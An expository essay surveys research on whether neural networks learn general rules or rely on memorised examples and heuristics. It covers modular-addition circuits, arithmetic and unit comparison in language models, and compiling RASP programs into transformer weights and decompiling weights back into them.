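The best-known dispute of this kind was about English verbs. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. It used the same connections for regular verbs such as "walk" and irregular ones such as "sing", and for a while it wrongly added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do. They argued that rule-like behaviour does not require an explicit rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that these errors appeared because the training had suddenly switched to mostly regular verbs, and that the network produced bizarre forms for some ordinary verbs, such as "membled" for "mailed". Pinker later argued that a rule adds "-ed" by default and memory supplies the exceptions.

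Regular behaviour alone does not show whether a system uses a general rule or remembered examples. Hahn and Chater's *Understanding "Rules"* (1998) points out that a system could form each new verb's past tense by copying the known verb that sounds most like it. It would then treat most verbs regularly, but might still turn the invented verb "spling" into something like "splang", because of "sing" and "ring". Such a system would reflect the structure of English without having a general rule or rules for exceptions.

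*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) studies this question in a language model, GPT-J, by looking at how it turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" (available, availability), and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfish, selfishness). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" are much less consistent, and for these a rule and an analogy can predict different nouns.

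The researchers chose GPT-J because its training text is public. They used the adjectives and nouns in that text to build two models, one that extracts rules and one that stores every example and compares new words with the stored ones. They made two versions of each model, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence, so that common words had more influence. They then invented 50 adjectives for each ending, such as "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns occurred in the training text. Finally, they recorded which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability in 12 prompts.

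| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Examples, each word once | Examples, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The figures show how often each model agreed with GPT-J. The models did about equally well on the regular endings. On the other two, the example model did best, provided it gave more weight to common words. The invented adjective "pepulative" illustrates why. The rule model predicted "-ity", which is usual after "-tive". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the example model predicted "-ness", which matched GPT-J's output.

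The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hofmann and colleagues draw, which is that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules here. When each word counted once, the example model agreed with GPT-J less often than the rule model did, so the example model's advantage depends on word frequency as well as analogy. For "-ive", the best example model was not significantly ahead of the best rule model. Even the best-matching model disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten, compared with about five for random guessing.

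They also argue against the dual account. If a rule produces "selfishness", it should not matter how often that word occurred in training. Yet for all ten endings they examined, including the most regular, GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when it was common than when it was rare. The effect was larger for endings with more competition between "-ity" and "-ness". This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual nouns, but it may also use a rule. The rule could favour "-ness" for every adjective in "-ish", while memory strengthens that preference for familiar words. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it uses such a rule.

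### How a small network adds on a clock

The most thoroughly analysed example of a network learning a general procedure is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking".

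The network represents each number as an angle. For a 12-hour clock, the angle between neighbouring hours is w = 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To add the numbers, it has to add the angles, but it does not hold the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines. Two identities from school trigonometry solve this:

`cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)`

`sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)`

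The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock.

The network then has to turn this angle into an answer, by giving each candidate c a score:

`cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)`

For c = 1 the score is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding. For c = 2 it is 0.87, for c = 4 it is 0, and for c = 7, on the opposite side of the clock, it is −1. The correct answer always has the highest score. Once the network has the cosine and sine of the total, this step needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input.

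On a single clock with 113 hours, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. So the network uses five clocks at once, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found several pieces of evidence that the network works like this. The vectors for the input numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the scores have only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activations.

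The ablations are stronger evidence, because a pattern in the activations could be a by-product of something else. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

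This network is a strong candidate for a tacit rule. The same few clocks contribute to the answer for every pair, including the 70 per cent it never saw, and no part of the network explicitly represents the instruction "add and take the remainder". For part of its training, it was also a real example of the "rogue" network that philosophers had imagined, in which one part follows a rule and another interferes. Midway through training, the whole network still failed on new pairs, but the part of its output at the five frequencies was already improving when measured separately. Accuracy on new pairs jumped later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

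Image generators can apparently learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model trained to add numbers shown as images also combined periodic features using these identities.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar network can learn a different procedure from the same data. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a clock with 59 hours to compare an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. The ordinary one learned the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

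If two numbers add up to 1 on the 12-hour clock, as 10 and 3 or 11 and 2 do, the halfway point between them lies on a line through the centre at 15°. Each total has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The network only has to determine which slice contains the halfway point. This is easier for MLP layers than the clock method because it requires absolute values instead of multiplication.

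The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite on the clock. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the totals are different. Numbers that are nearly opposite give a point near the centre, where the slices are narrow. A network using this method should therefore favour the correct answer less strongly the further apart the two numbers are on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention but not in the ordinary one. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

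The network got only 33 per cent of pairs right with one circle but 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get every pair right.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both networks follow the same, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Networks can do something similar even when the size of the clock is prime. Each neuron is active only for a set of totals that are close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is the only total that several such sets share. They prove this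 for idealised neurons and report that real ones fit the description in transformers and MLP networks with up to four layers. They also predict that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their test results match this prediction.

The two networks use the same rule if the rule is "narrow down the total on several circles", but not if it includes how to combine the two numbers. Hahn and Chater had warned that claims about rules are empty unless they specify a level of description, since a programmer can write even a search for the most similar example as a set of if–then rules. Both levels are useful here, because the more abstract description predicts how many circles a network will need and the more detailed one predicts which pairs will be hard for it.

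### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and the methods researchers have found in them look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J handle prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers small enough to be single tokens. The main results are for the smaller Llama model.

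Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, 1.5 per cent of the total, were needed for most of the model's performance. The researchers recorded each of these neurons' activations for every pair of numbers and found that many followed simple patterns. Some neurons were active when one number was even or fell within a certain range. Others depended on the result, such as one that responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the answers in that range.

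Simple associations like these can add up to an exact answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron adds a point to every answer between 150 and 180, another to every answer between 140 and 165, and a third to every answer ending in 8. Then 157 and 168 get two points each, and only 158 gets three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the heuristics contribute independently and in no particular order.

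An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers then ablated all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts to which that heuristic applied, and generally fell less on other prompts. They also found that ablating neurons for the heuristics that should apply to a particular prompt reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons for other heuristics. In Pythia, ablating 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero from the earliest stage of training at which the model could do arithmetic well.

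The heuristics also help explain the model's mistakes. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong than to the prompts it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct answer somewhat less support in total.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter where their patterns suggest they should, but weaker evidence that no general procedure is at work. A general procedure can also consist of neurons with simple patterns, as in McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition. A researcher who looked at that network one neuron at a time would find neurons that respond to different sets of totals, and might well describe the collection as a bag of heuristics. We have to compare the neurons to see that a few wave formulas describe nearly all of them. Nikankin and colleagues searched for types of heuristic defined in advance, which they acknowledge may impose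 human categories on the model.

### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe some of the same models differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia with 6.9 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model represents a number partly by its overall size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together these form a kind of helix. Patching in a helix fitted to the numbers preserved most of the effect of patching the real activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the clock method, turning the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. They did not establish exactly how the models compute the new helix from the other two, which is the step that distinguishes the clock method from the pizza method in the small networks.

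The clock and heuristics accounts may therefore be compatible. A number's position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit, so a neuron that reads this position would look like a heuristic for "ends in 8". The heuristics could be how individual neurons read and write a shared representation. Whether the whole mechanism counts as a clock depends on the missing step.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a total near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Hahn and Chater had noted that people's reports of their own rules also need independent support, since people sometimes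 report rules they did not follow.

The pathway for last digits is more general than it may seem. It uses something like a table of digit pairs, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". That feature also became active when no sum was written, such as when the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Since each number has ten possible last digits, 100 such entries would cover the last digits of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. By Gareth Evans's test, this is much closer to the speaker with twenty shared states than to the one with a separate state for every sentence, because removing one entry should affect every sum of numbers ending in those two digits.

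A lookup table can also be part of a general rule. The school method of addition relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and it works for numbers of any length because it applies the same table to every column and passes the carry along. Anthropic's account of this sum includes no such repetition.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

A general procedure and shortcuts conflict more clearly when a model compares quantities. The general procedure is to convert both quantities to one unit and compare the results. The shortcuts are to favour the larger number (110) or the larger unit (the metre). In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights on lengths and masses.

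They measured how close each comparison is by a margin:

`margin = log(number₁) − log(number₂) + log(unit₁) − log(unit₂)`

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. With base-10 logarithms and units in metres, the margin between 110 cm and 1.2 m is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. All the models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and much less accurate when it was near zero.

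Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one quantity to the other. The table gives the share of the variation that each set of predictors explained for the smallest Qwen model on metric lengths. "Close comparisons" are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Predictors | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 69% | 2% |
| The size of each quantity on a common scale | 69% | 4% |
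| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

In the last row, two crude facts predict the model's preferences better than the correct calculation does. The margin explains only 2 per cent of the variation in these close comparisons, a sign that the model is not comparing the quantities precisely. The margin hardly varies there, but that alone would not produce so low a figure. If a model always preferred the larger quantity by a fixed amount, and the margins were spread evenly, the margin would still explain about 75 per cent of the variation.

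Sasaki and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that carry the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced the values along them with values from other prompts. This changed the answers as predicted more reliably than replacing the sizes of the two quantities on a common scale, which suggests that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units without first converting the quantities to a common scale. However, the two differences add up exactly to the margin, so a model that computed both precisely and added them would follow the general rule perfectly, just by a different method from the one taught at school. The evidence for heuristics is therefore the errors and the success of the crude predictors, not the interventions. Sasaki and colleagues also say that they cannot rule out exact computation, which might exist alongside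 the heuristics in the same model.

A version of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model that writes out its reasoning before it answers often converted the units explicitly and correctly, sometimes in both directions. For easy comparisons, it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was clearly larger.

All the findings about arithmetic in language models concern answers that a model produces at once, without writing any steps, in what researchers call a single forward pass. GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are also well behind the models of late 2026. A current model can write out a long calculation or run a program to do it. The findings are therefore evidence about what the weights of particular models do in one pass, not about the limits of what a current model can do.

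### When heuristics add up to a rule

Nikankin and colleagues describe the bag of heuristics as a combination of many memorised rules, which is right in one sense. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 responds to a general condition that covers thousands of subtractions, and it is a single cause of part of the answer to each. It could count as a small tacit rule, but it is a rule about a range of results, not the rule for subtraction. Researchers who name a rule should therefore ask whether the whole rule has a common cause or only its pieces do.

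Showing that each piece would be unreliable by itself does not help distinguish a general rule from heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. By that definition, a single circle in the pizza network is a heuristic, since it gets two-thirds of the pairs wrong, but most steps in the school method would be heuristics too.

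A better guide is whether knowing some of the pieces lets us predict the others. In the modular-addition network, once we know the five frequencies, we can predict what most neurons will do for pairs of numbers we have not examined. If knowing some of a language model's arithmetic neurons let us predict the rest, we would have good reason to think the model uses one procedure. If each new neuron needed its own description, as the knowledge atoms did in Smolensky's network for Ohm's law, a bag of heuristics would be the better account. Real models may well fall between these two cases.

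Testing a network on unseen inputs can help distinguish a general rule from remembered examples, but only if those inputs are unlike the training examples. Nanda and colleagues chose their training pairs at random, so each number appeared in each position about 34 times, and every unseen pair was close to some training pairs. A harder test would leave a whole block out of training, such as all pairs in which both numbers are between 40 and 60. A network using the clock method should answer correctly throughout the block, while one relying on nearby examples should do worst in the middle.

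Researchers usually can't control a language model's training data, so they have to construct inputs that the data are unlikely to cover.

| Test | One general procedure | Heuristics | Remembered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which familiar cues disagree | Accuracy stays the same | Errors follow the stronger cue | Errors follow the most similar familiar case |
| Common and rare inputs of equal difficulty | Similar accuracy | Similar accuracy if the same heuristics apply | Better on common inputs |
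| Ablation of one part | Damage across the whole task | Damage wherever that part's condition holds | Damage to a few similar cases |
| Much longer inputs | Works if the procedure can repeat its steps | Fails where no heuristic applies | Fails |

No single test is conclusive. The pizza network has one general procedure, yet it does worse on certain pairs when it is restricted to a single circle. Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. Success on longer inputs suggests a short program that repeats its steps, but a model that has one can still fail on them if it has too few layers to finish. A claim becomes convincing when several tests agree, particularly if the researcher predicted which inputs the model would get wrong, as the pizza account predicts worse performance on numbers opposite each other on the circle.

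Quantity comparison could supply such a test. Suppose a prompt states that one "zarn" is 37 cm and asks which is larger, 3 zarns or 1.2 m. The model can't have memorised anything about zarns and metres. Choosing the larger number would give 3 zarns, while choosing the larger unit would give 1.2 m. Calculation shows that 3 zarns are 111 cm, so 1.2 m is correct. If the prompt then redefines the zarn as 43 cm, each shortcut still gives the same answer, but the correct answer becomes 3 zarns. A model that switched its answer at the right point, for many invented units and without writing any steps, would be using the stated length in something close to a general procedure. One that gave the same answer both times would be relying on which number or which unit is larger.

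## Writing programs into transformers and reading programs out

If a network uses one general procedure, someone should be able to write it as a short program. To test this on transformers, researchers first needed a programming language limited to operations they can perform. Researchers have since used such languages to turn programs into weights and to recover programs from weights.

### RASP and Tracr

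Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced the programming language RASP in 2021. A variable in RASP holds a value for every position in the text, and a program starts with the tokens and their positions. *Select* compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition. *Aggregate* then gives each position the average of a variable over the positions selected for it. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does, while element-wise operations, which change the value at each position separately, do what an MLP layer does.

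This program reverses a string:

`flip = select(keys = index, queries = length − index − 1, condition = equal)`

`reversed = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

In "cab", the positions are 0, 1 and 2 and the length is 3, so the queries are 2, 1 and 0. Position 0 selects position 2 and gets "b", position 1 selects itself and gets "a", and position 2 selects position 0 and gets "c". The result is "bac". The program can compute the length with the same operations. If every position averages a variable that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, each gets 1/3, and an element-wise operation turns this into 3.

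In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr determines which variables depend on which others and what values each can take. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, builds an attention head or MLP block for each operation, and arranges these in layers so that each result is computed before another component uses it.

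Lindner and colleagues wanted networks with known mechanisms for testing interpretability methods. Several researchers have since trained models to recover the RASP program from the weights Tracr produces. This is easier than reading an ordinary network, because Tracr keeps each variable in its own dimensions, which training need not do.

### Condition–action rules in the weights

RASP was designed for analysing sequences. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a language designed for generating text from a pattern in the prompt. One of its prompts starts with a worked example, `Q B C V D E A D E V B C`, and ends with a new question, `Q F G V J K L A`. Q marks a question and A an answer. The example's answer swaps the strings on either side of V, so the correct continuation is "J K L V F G".

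Their program is a production system, a list of rules that each have a condition and an action. Suppose the network has just produced J. The rule for continuing a string is roughly this:

- Condition: find a position in the new question where the preceding symbol is the same as the latest symbol, and which is not the start of a string.
- Action: copy the symbol at that position.

The position of K meets the condition, so the network produces K. It then produces L in the same way. After L the string is finished and no position meets the condition. Other rules then find that V followed the corresponding string in the example's answer, and copy V from the new question.

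The rules reach the weights through three levels:

1. A researcher writes the rules in a language called PSL (Production System Language).
2. A compiler turns each rule into one layer of a symbolic machine, in which every position has a query, a key and a value. The condition determines the query and the key, and the action determines the value.
3. A second compiler gives each variable a block of units, with one unit for each possible value, and calculates weights that produce the required queries, keys and values.

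For the rule above, the query specifies that the preceding symbol is J, that it belongs to the new question, and that the position is not the start of a string. (The real rule also checks a bookkeeping variable.) K's position matches on all three conditions, L's on two and J's on one. The network divides the number of matches by the number required and attends only where the result is exactly 1, so it copies K without blending in other symbols. The full program has 24 rules for parsing the prompt and seven for generating the answer.

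These rules are unusually easy to find in the weights because each rule has its own layer, with separate weights for the condition and the action. This partly meets Pylyshyn's requirement that something physical should correspond to each part of an explicit rule. But the layers run in a fixed order, each applying its own weights to its input, and no process fetches a rule and decodes it. The rules are therefore tacit, even though a researcher wrote them out before compiling them.

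### One Turing machine and a universal one

Smolensky and colleagues also prove that PSL can express any computable function. They give one construction for a network that implements a particular Turing machine and another for a network that implements a universal machine.

A network can store a program in its weights or receive it as input. Turing's machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, for example, follows a table in which each line pairs a condition with an action. A network built for this machine alone has the table in its weights, so a researcher who wanted it to print 1 first would have to change the weights. A network built as a universal machine receives the table in its input, and its weights contain only the rules for finding the relevant line and carrying it out.

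The universal network therefore has explicit rules and an interpreter, while the network for a single machine has neither. Both are networks of the same kind, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which arrangement a trained transformer has.

The constructions also don't show that training would produce either one. Smolensky and colleagues describe their subject as "computability, and not learnability". Unlike ordinary transformers, their networks have no MLP layers, and attention picks one position or none. One parsing rule also requires positions to attend to later ones, which language models don't allow.

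Smolensky and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on prompts of this kind, with random pairs of lower-case letters as symbols. A small GPT-style transformer completed 99.97 per cent of new prompts correctly. It completed fewer than 1 per cent correctly when the symbols were pairs of capital letters, which had appeared in training only in prompts that repeated a single symbol. The compiled rules would treat those symbols like any others, so the trained network's solution evidently depends much more on particular symbols.

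### Earlier attempts to read rules out

Researchers were extracting rules from trained networks before transformers existed. In the early 1990s, Lee Giles and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a string one symbol at a time, to recognise simple formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as "the number of 1s is even". Giles's group divided the space of the network's activations into regions and recorded, for each region, which region each symbol led to. The regions and the moves between them form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of transitions. An automaton that checks for an even number of 1s needs only two states, and each 1 switches it from one to the other.

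John Kolen objected in 1993 that this method can produce illusory automata. A network's activations vary continuously, and small differences within one region can grow until they matter. The number of states a researcher finds may therefore depend on how finely they divide the space.

Another approach was to build the form of the rules into the network before training it. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) did this with RuleNet, a network that transforms strings of four letters. Its training examples followed rules such as "if the first letter is f, g or h, or the third is a, b, c, d or i, output the fourth letter, then h, then the second letter, then the first", which turns "hedk" into "kheh". RuleNet had separate units for categories of letters and for conditions, and separate sets of weights for actions. During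 training, the researchers repeatedly replaced the learned weights with the nearest set that corresponded exactly to rules of this form.

In almost every run that covered the training examples, RuleNet recovered the rules behind them. On four sets of rules it got every test string right after training on about 5 per cent of the possible examples, while two other kinds of network got between 7 and 35 per cent right. The result shows that a network benefits from being restricted to the right kind of rule, but it provides little evidence about unrestricted networks, because McMillan and colleagues had ensured that RuleNet's weights would be readable as rules. Dan Friedman and colleagues used a similar strategy in 2023, training modified transformers whose weights translate directly into Python programs.

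### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started from transformers trained in the standard way. Their method rewrites the whole network as a very long program and then shortens it.

The program is in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses softmax. It starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. In the first layer, an attention head compares vectors that are each the sum of a token part and a position part. Let t and p stand for the token and position that issue the query, and t′ and p′ for those that supply the key. If E and P are the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors, and M combines the head's query and key weights, the match score is

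`(Et + Pp)ᵀM(Et′ + Pp′) = tᵀ(EᵀME)t′ + tᵀ(EᵀMP)p′ + pᵀ(PᵀME)t′ + pᵀ(PᵀMP)p′`

Each of the four terms becomes a *select* in the program. The rewriting makes the weights easier to read because EᵀME has a row and a column for every token, so one can look up how strongly "14" attends to "23". The rows and columns of M correspond instead to directions in the residual stream, which may mean nothing by themselves.

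Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each attention or MLP block, makes it harder to separate the contributions of a vector's parts. It divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts together. Suppose a vector is the sum of two parts, (2, −2) and (1, −1). The sum, (3, −3), has a standard deviation of 3, so the first part contributes 2/3 to the first entry of the result. If the second part is (4, −4) instead, the standard deviation is 6, and the first part contributes only 1/3. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the standard deviation with almost no effect on the output. They prove that the program computes the same function as the transformer when the replacement is exact.

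At this stage, the program isn't evidence that the network contains a simple rule, because every transformer that meets the assumption has such a program. It's also usually far too long to read. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, because every head adds its own version of each variable and the MLP layer then doubles the total. The program for a one-layer network has 56 lines, while the one for a four-layer network has 16,201,616.

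Huang and colleagues shorten the program in two steps:

1. *Causal pruning.* They put an adjustable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. They then train the gates to keep the output close to the original while leaving as few open as possible, and train the fixed numbers for layer normalisation at the same time. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune whole components first, then individual paths, then single *selects*.
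2. *Replacement by primitives.* They try to replace each remaining table or MLP operation with a simple one from a list, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". They accept a replacement if the program still matches the network closely enough. Where nothing on the list fits, they examine which inputs to the operation produce which outputs.

Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. To match on an input, the program must rank the same token first as the network does at every position where the network has to give an answer. The program is compared with the network's output rather than the correct answer, so it must also reproduce the network's mistakes to match on those inputs.

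The final step sometimes lowers accuracy. Two of the published programs fell from above 90 per cent to 80 and 86 per cent, although another network's program for each of those tasks stayed above 90 per cent. Primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the *selects* and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The rest were not on the list, and people still had to interpret many of them.

### A program for copying a string

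One of the networks had two layers with one attention head each. It learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Apart from special cases for the markers, the program that Huang and colleagues recovered amounts to this:

1. `s1 = select(keys = position, queries = position, condition: key = query − 1)`
2. `a1 = aggregate(s1, token)`
3. `s2 = select(keys = a1, queries = token, condition: key = query)`
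4. `a2 = aggregate(s2, token)`
5. `scores = a2`
6. `bias = a fixed preference for the end marker`
7. `prediction = softmax(scores + bias)`

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already copied the first two numbers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| a1 (previous token) | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

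Lines 1 and 2 fill in the bottom row. At position 8 the token is 23, so line 3 looks for a position where a1 is 23 and finds position 4. Line 4 fetches the token there, 6, and line 5 makes it the most probable next token. After the network has copied 9, the same lookup leads to the separator instead of a number, so the bias in line 6 makes the network output the end marker. At the separator, a special case fetches the first number in the list.

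This is the mechanism of an induction head, recovered here by an automatic procedure. The program matched the network on 94 per cent of the test inputs. It also shows why the numbers must be unique. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, two positions come immediately after a 23, so line 4 would return an even blend of 6 and 9.

When numbers in a list may repeat but no pair of neighbours does, the network has to look at two tokens. Huang and colleagues decompiled one such network at two points in its training. In the earlier program, one *select* matches the current token and another matches the token before it, and only the right position scores highly on both. In the later program, an MLP layer first combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable, and one *select* compares these combinations. The network was almost perfect at both points, so the change in procedure was not visible in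 its behaviour.

### Programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Staying accurate on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had earlier conjectured that transformers do this on tasks that have a short RASP program. The idea is plausible because a program like the one for copying doesn't depend on the length of the list. But a network trained on such a task may not use the short program, and decompilation can test whether it does.

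For each task, Huang and colleagues took the network that generalised best among many they had trained.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs are very short, such as the three-line one that finds the most frequent letter in a string. It averages all the tokens, uses the averages as scores, and applies softmax. For "banana", the scores for a, n and b are in the ratio 3:2:1. The one-layer network with 56 lines and the four-layer network with more than 16 million lines both reduced to this program.

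The program for brackets nested up to four deep must track how many brackets are open. Attention can only average, so it gives the shares of opening and closing brackets, not their numbers. But every input has exactly one start marker, so the marker's share is that of a single token. After the start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shares of opening and closing brackets differ by 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. An MLP operation uses these shares to allow another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is.

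Networks that generalise are usually the ones from which a program can be recovered, but there are exceptions in both directions. Huang and colleagues trained ten more networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. On the most-frequent-letter task, all ten generalised and decompiled to the same program. On the task with lists of unique neighbouring pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings, none of the ten generalised to the longest inputs, yet two could be decompiled.

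The networks that failed to generalise are also a weak comparison group. The network trained on binary addition got only half of the inputs right, even at lengths it had trained on. One of the three trained on formal languages got 88 per cent of the longest inputs right, just short of the 90 per cent threshold for generalising.

### Who reads the program

The copying network is good evidence for a tacit rule. One head finds the previous token for every number in every list, and pruning shows that a few such mechanisms are enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's behaviour. But the rule may be less unified than it looks in the program. "The key equals the query" is one condition in D-RASP, but the network has to learn a table with a high entry for each of the 150 numbers paired with itself. Damage to one entry would affect the copying of one number, much as the loss of one state in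 Gareth Evans's example affects the sentences with one name. Having to learn an entry for each symbol may also be why Smolensky and colleagues' trained networks failed on symbols they had hardly seen.

The seven lines of the recovered program describe the network, as a Turing machine's table describes the machine. The network doesn't read them, so a researcher would have to change its weights to make it copy lists backwards. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for that task and recovered a different program from it.

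They also trained each network on a single task, so none of the networks needed an interpreter. Decompiling a small transformer trained to follow many instructions could help show whether it had learned a switch or an interpreter. Separate lines of code for each instruction would suggest a switch, while an interpreter should appear as lines that look up the parts of any instruction and act on them.

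### When decompilation fails

When Huang and colleagues fail to read a program out of a network that doesn't generalise, they take the failure as a sign that the network probably relies on something more tangled than a short program. That may often be true, but the failure doesn't prove it.

Five of the networks for formal languages generalised perfectly but could not be decompiled, because the method could not replace the changing number in layer normalisation with a fixed one. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep, though the method produced similar programs for depths of two, four and twelve. The network for depth three probably has a comparable procedure that uses layer normalisation, which D-RASP can't express.

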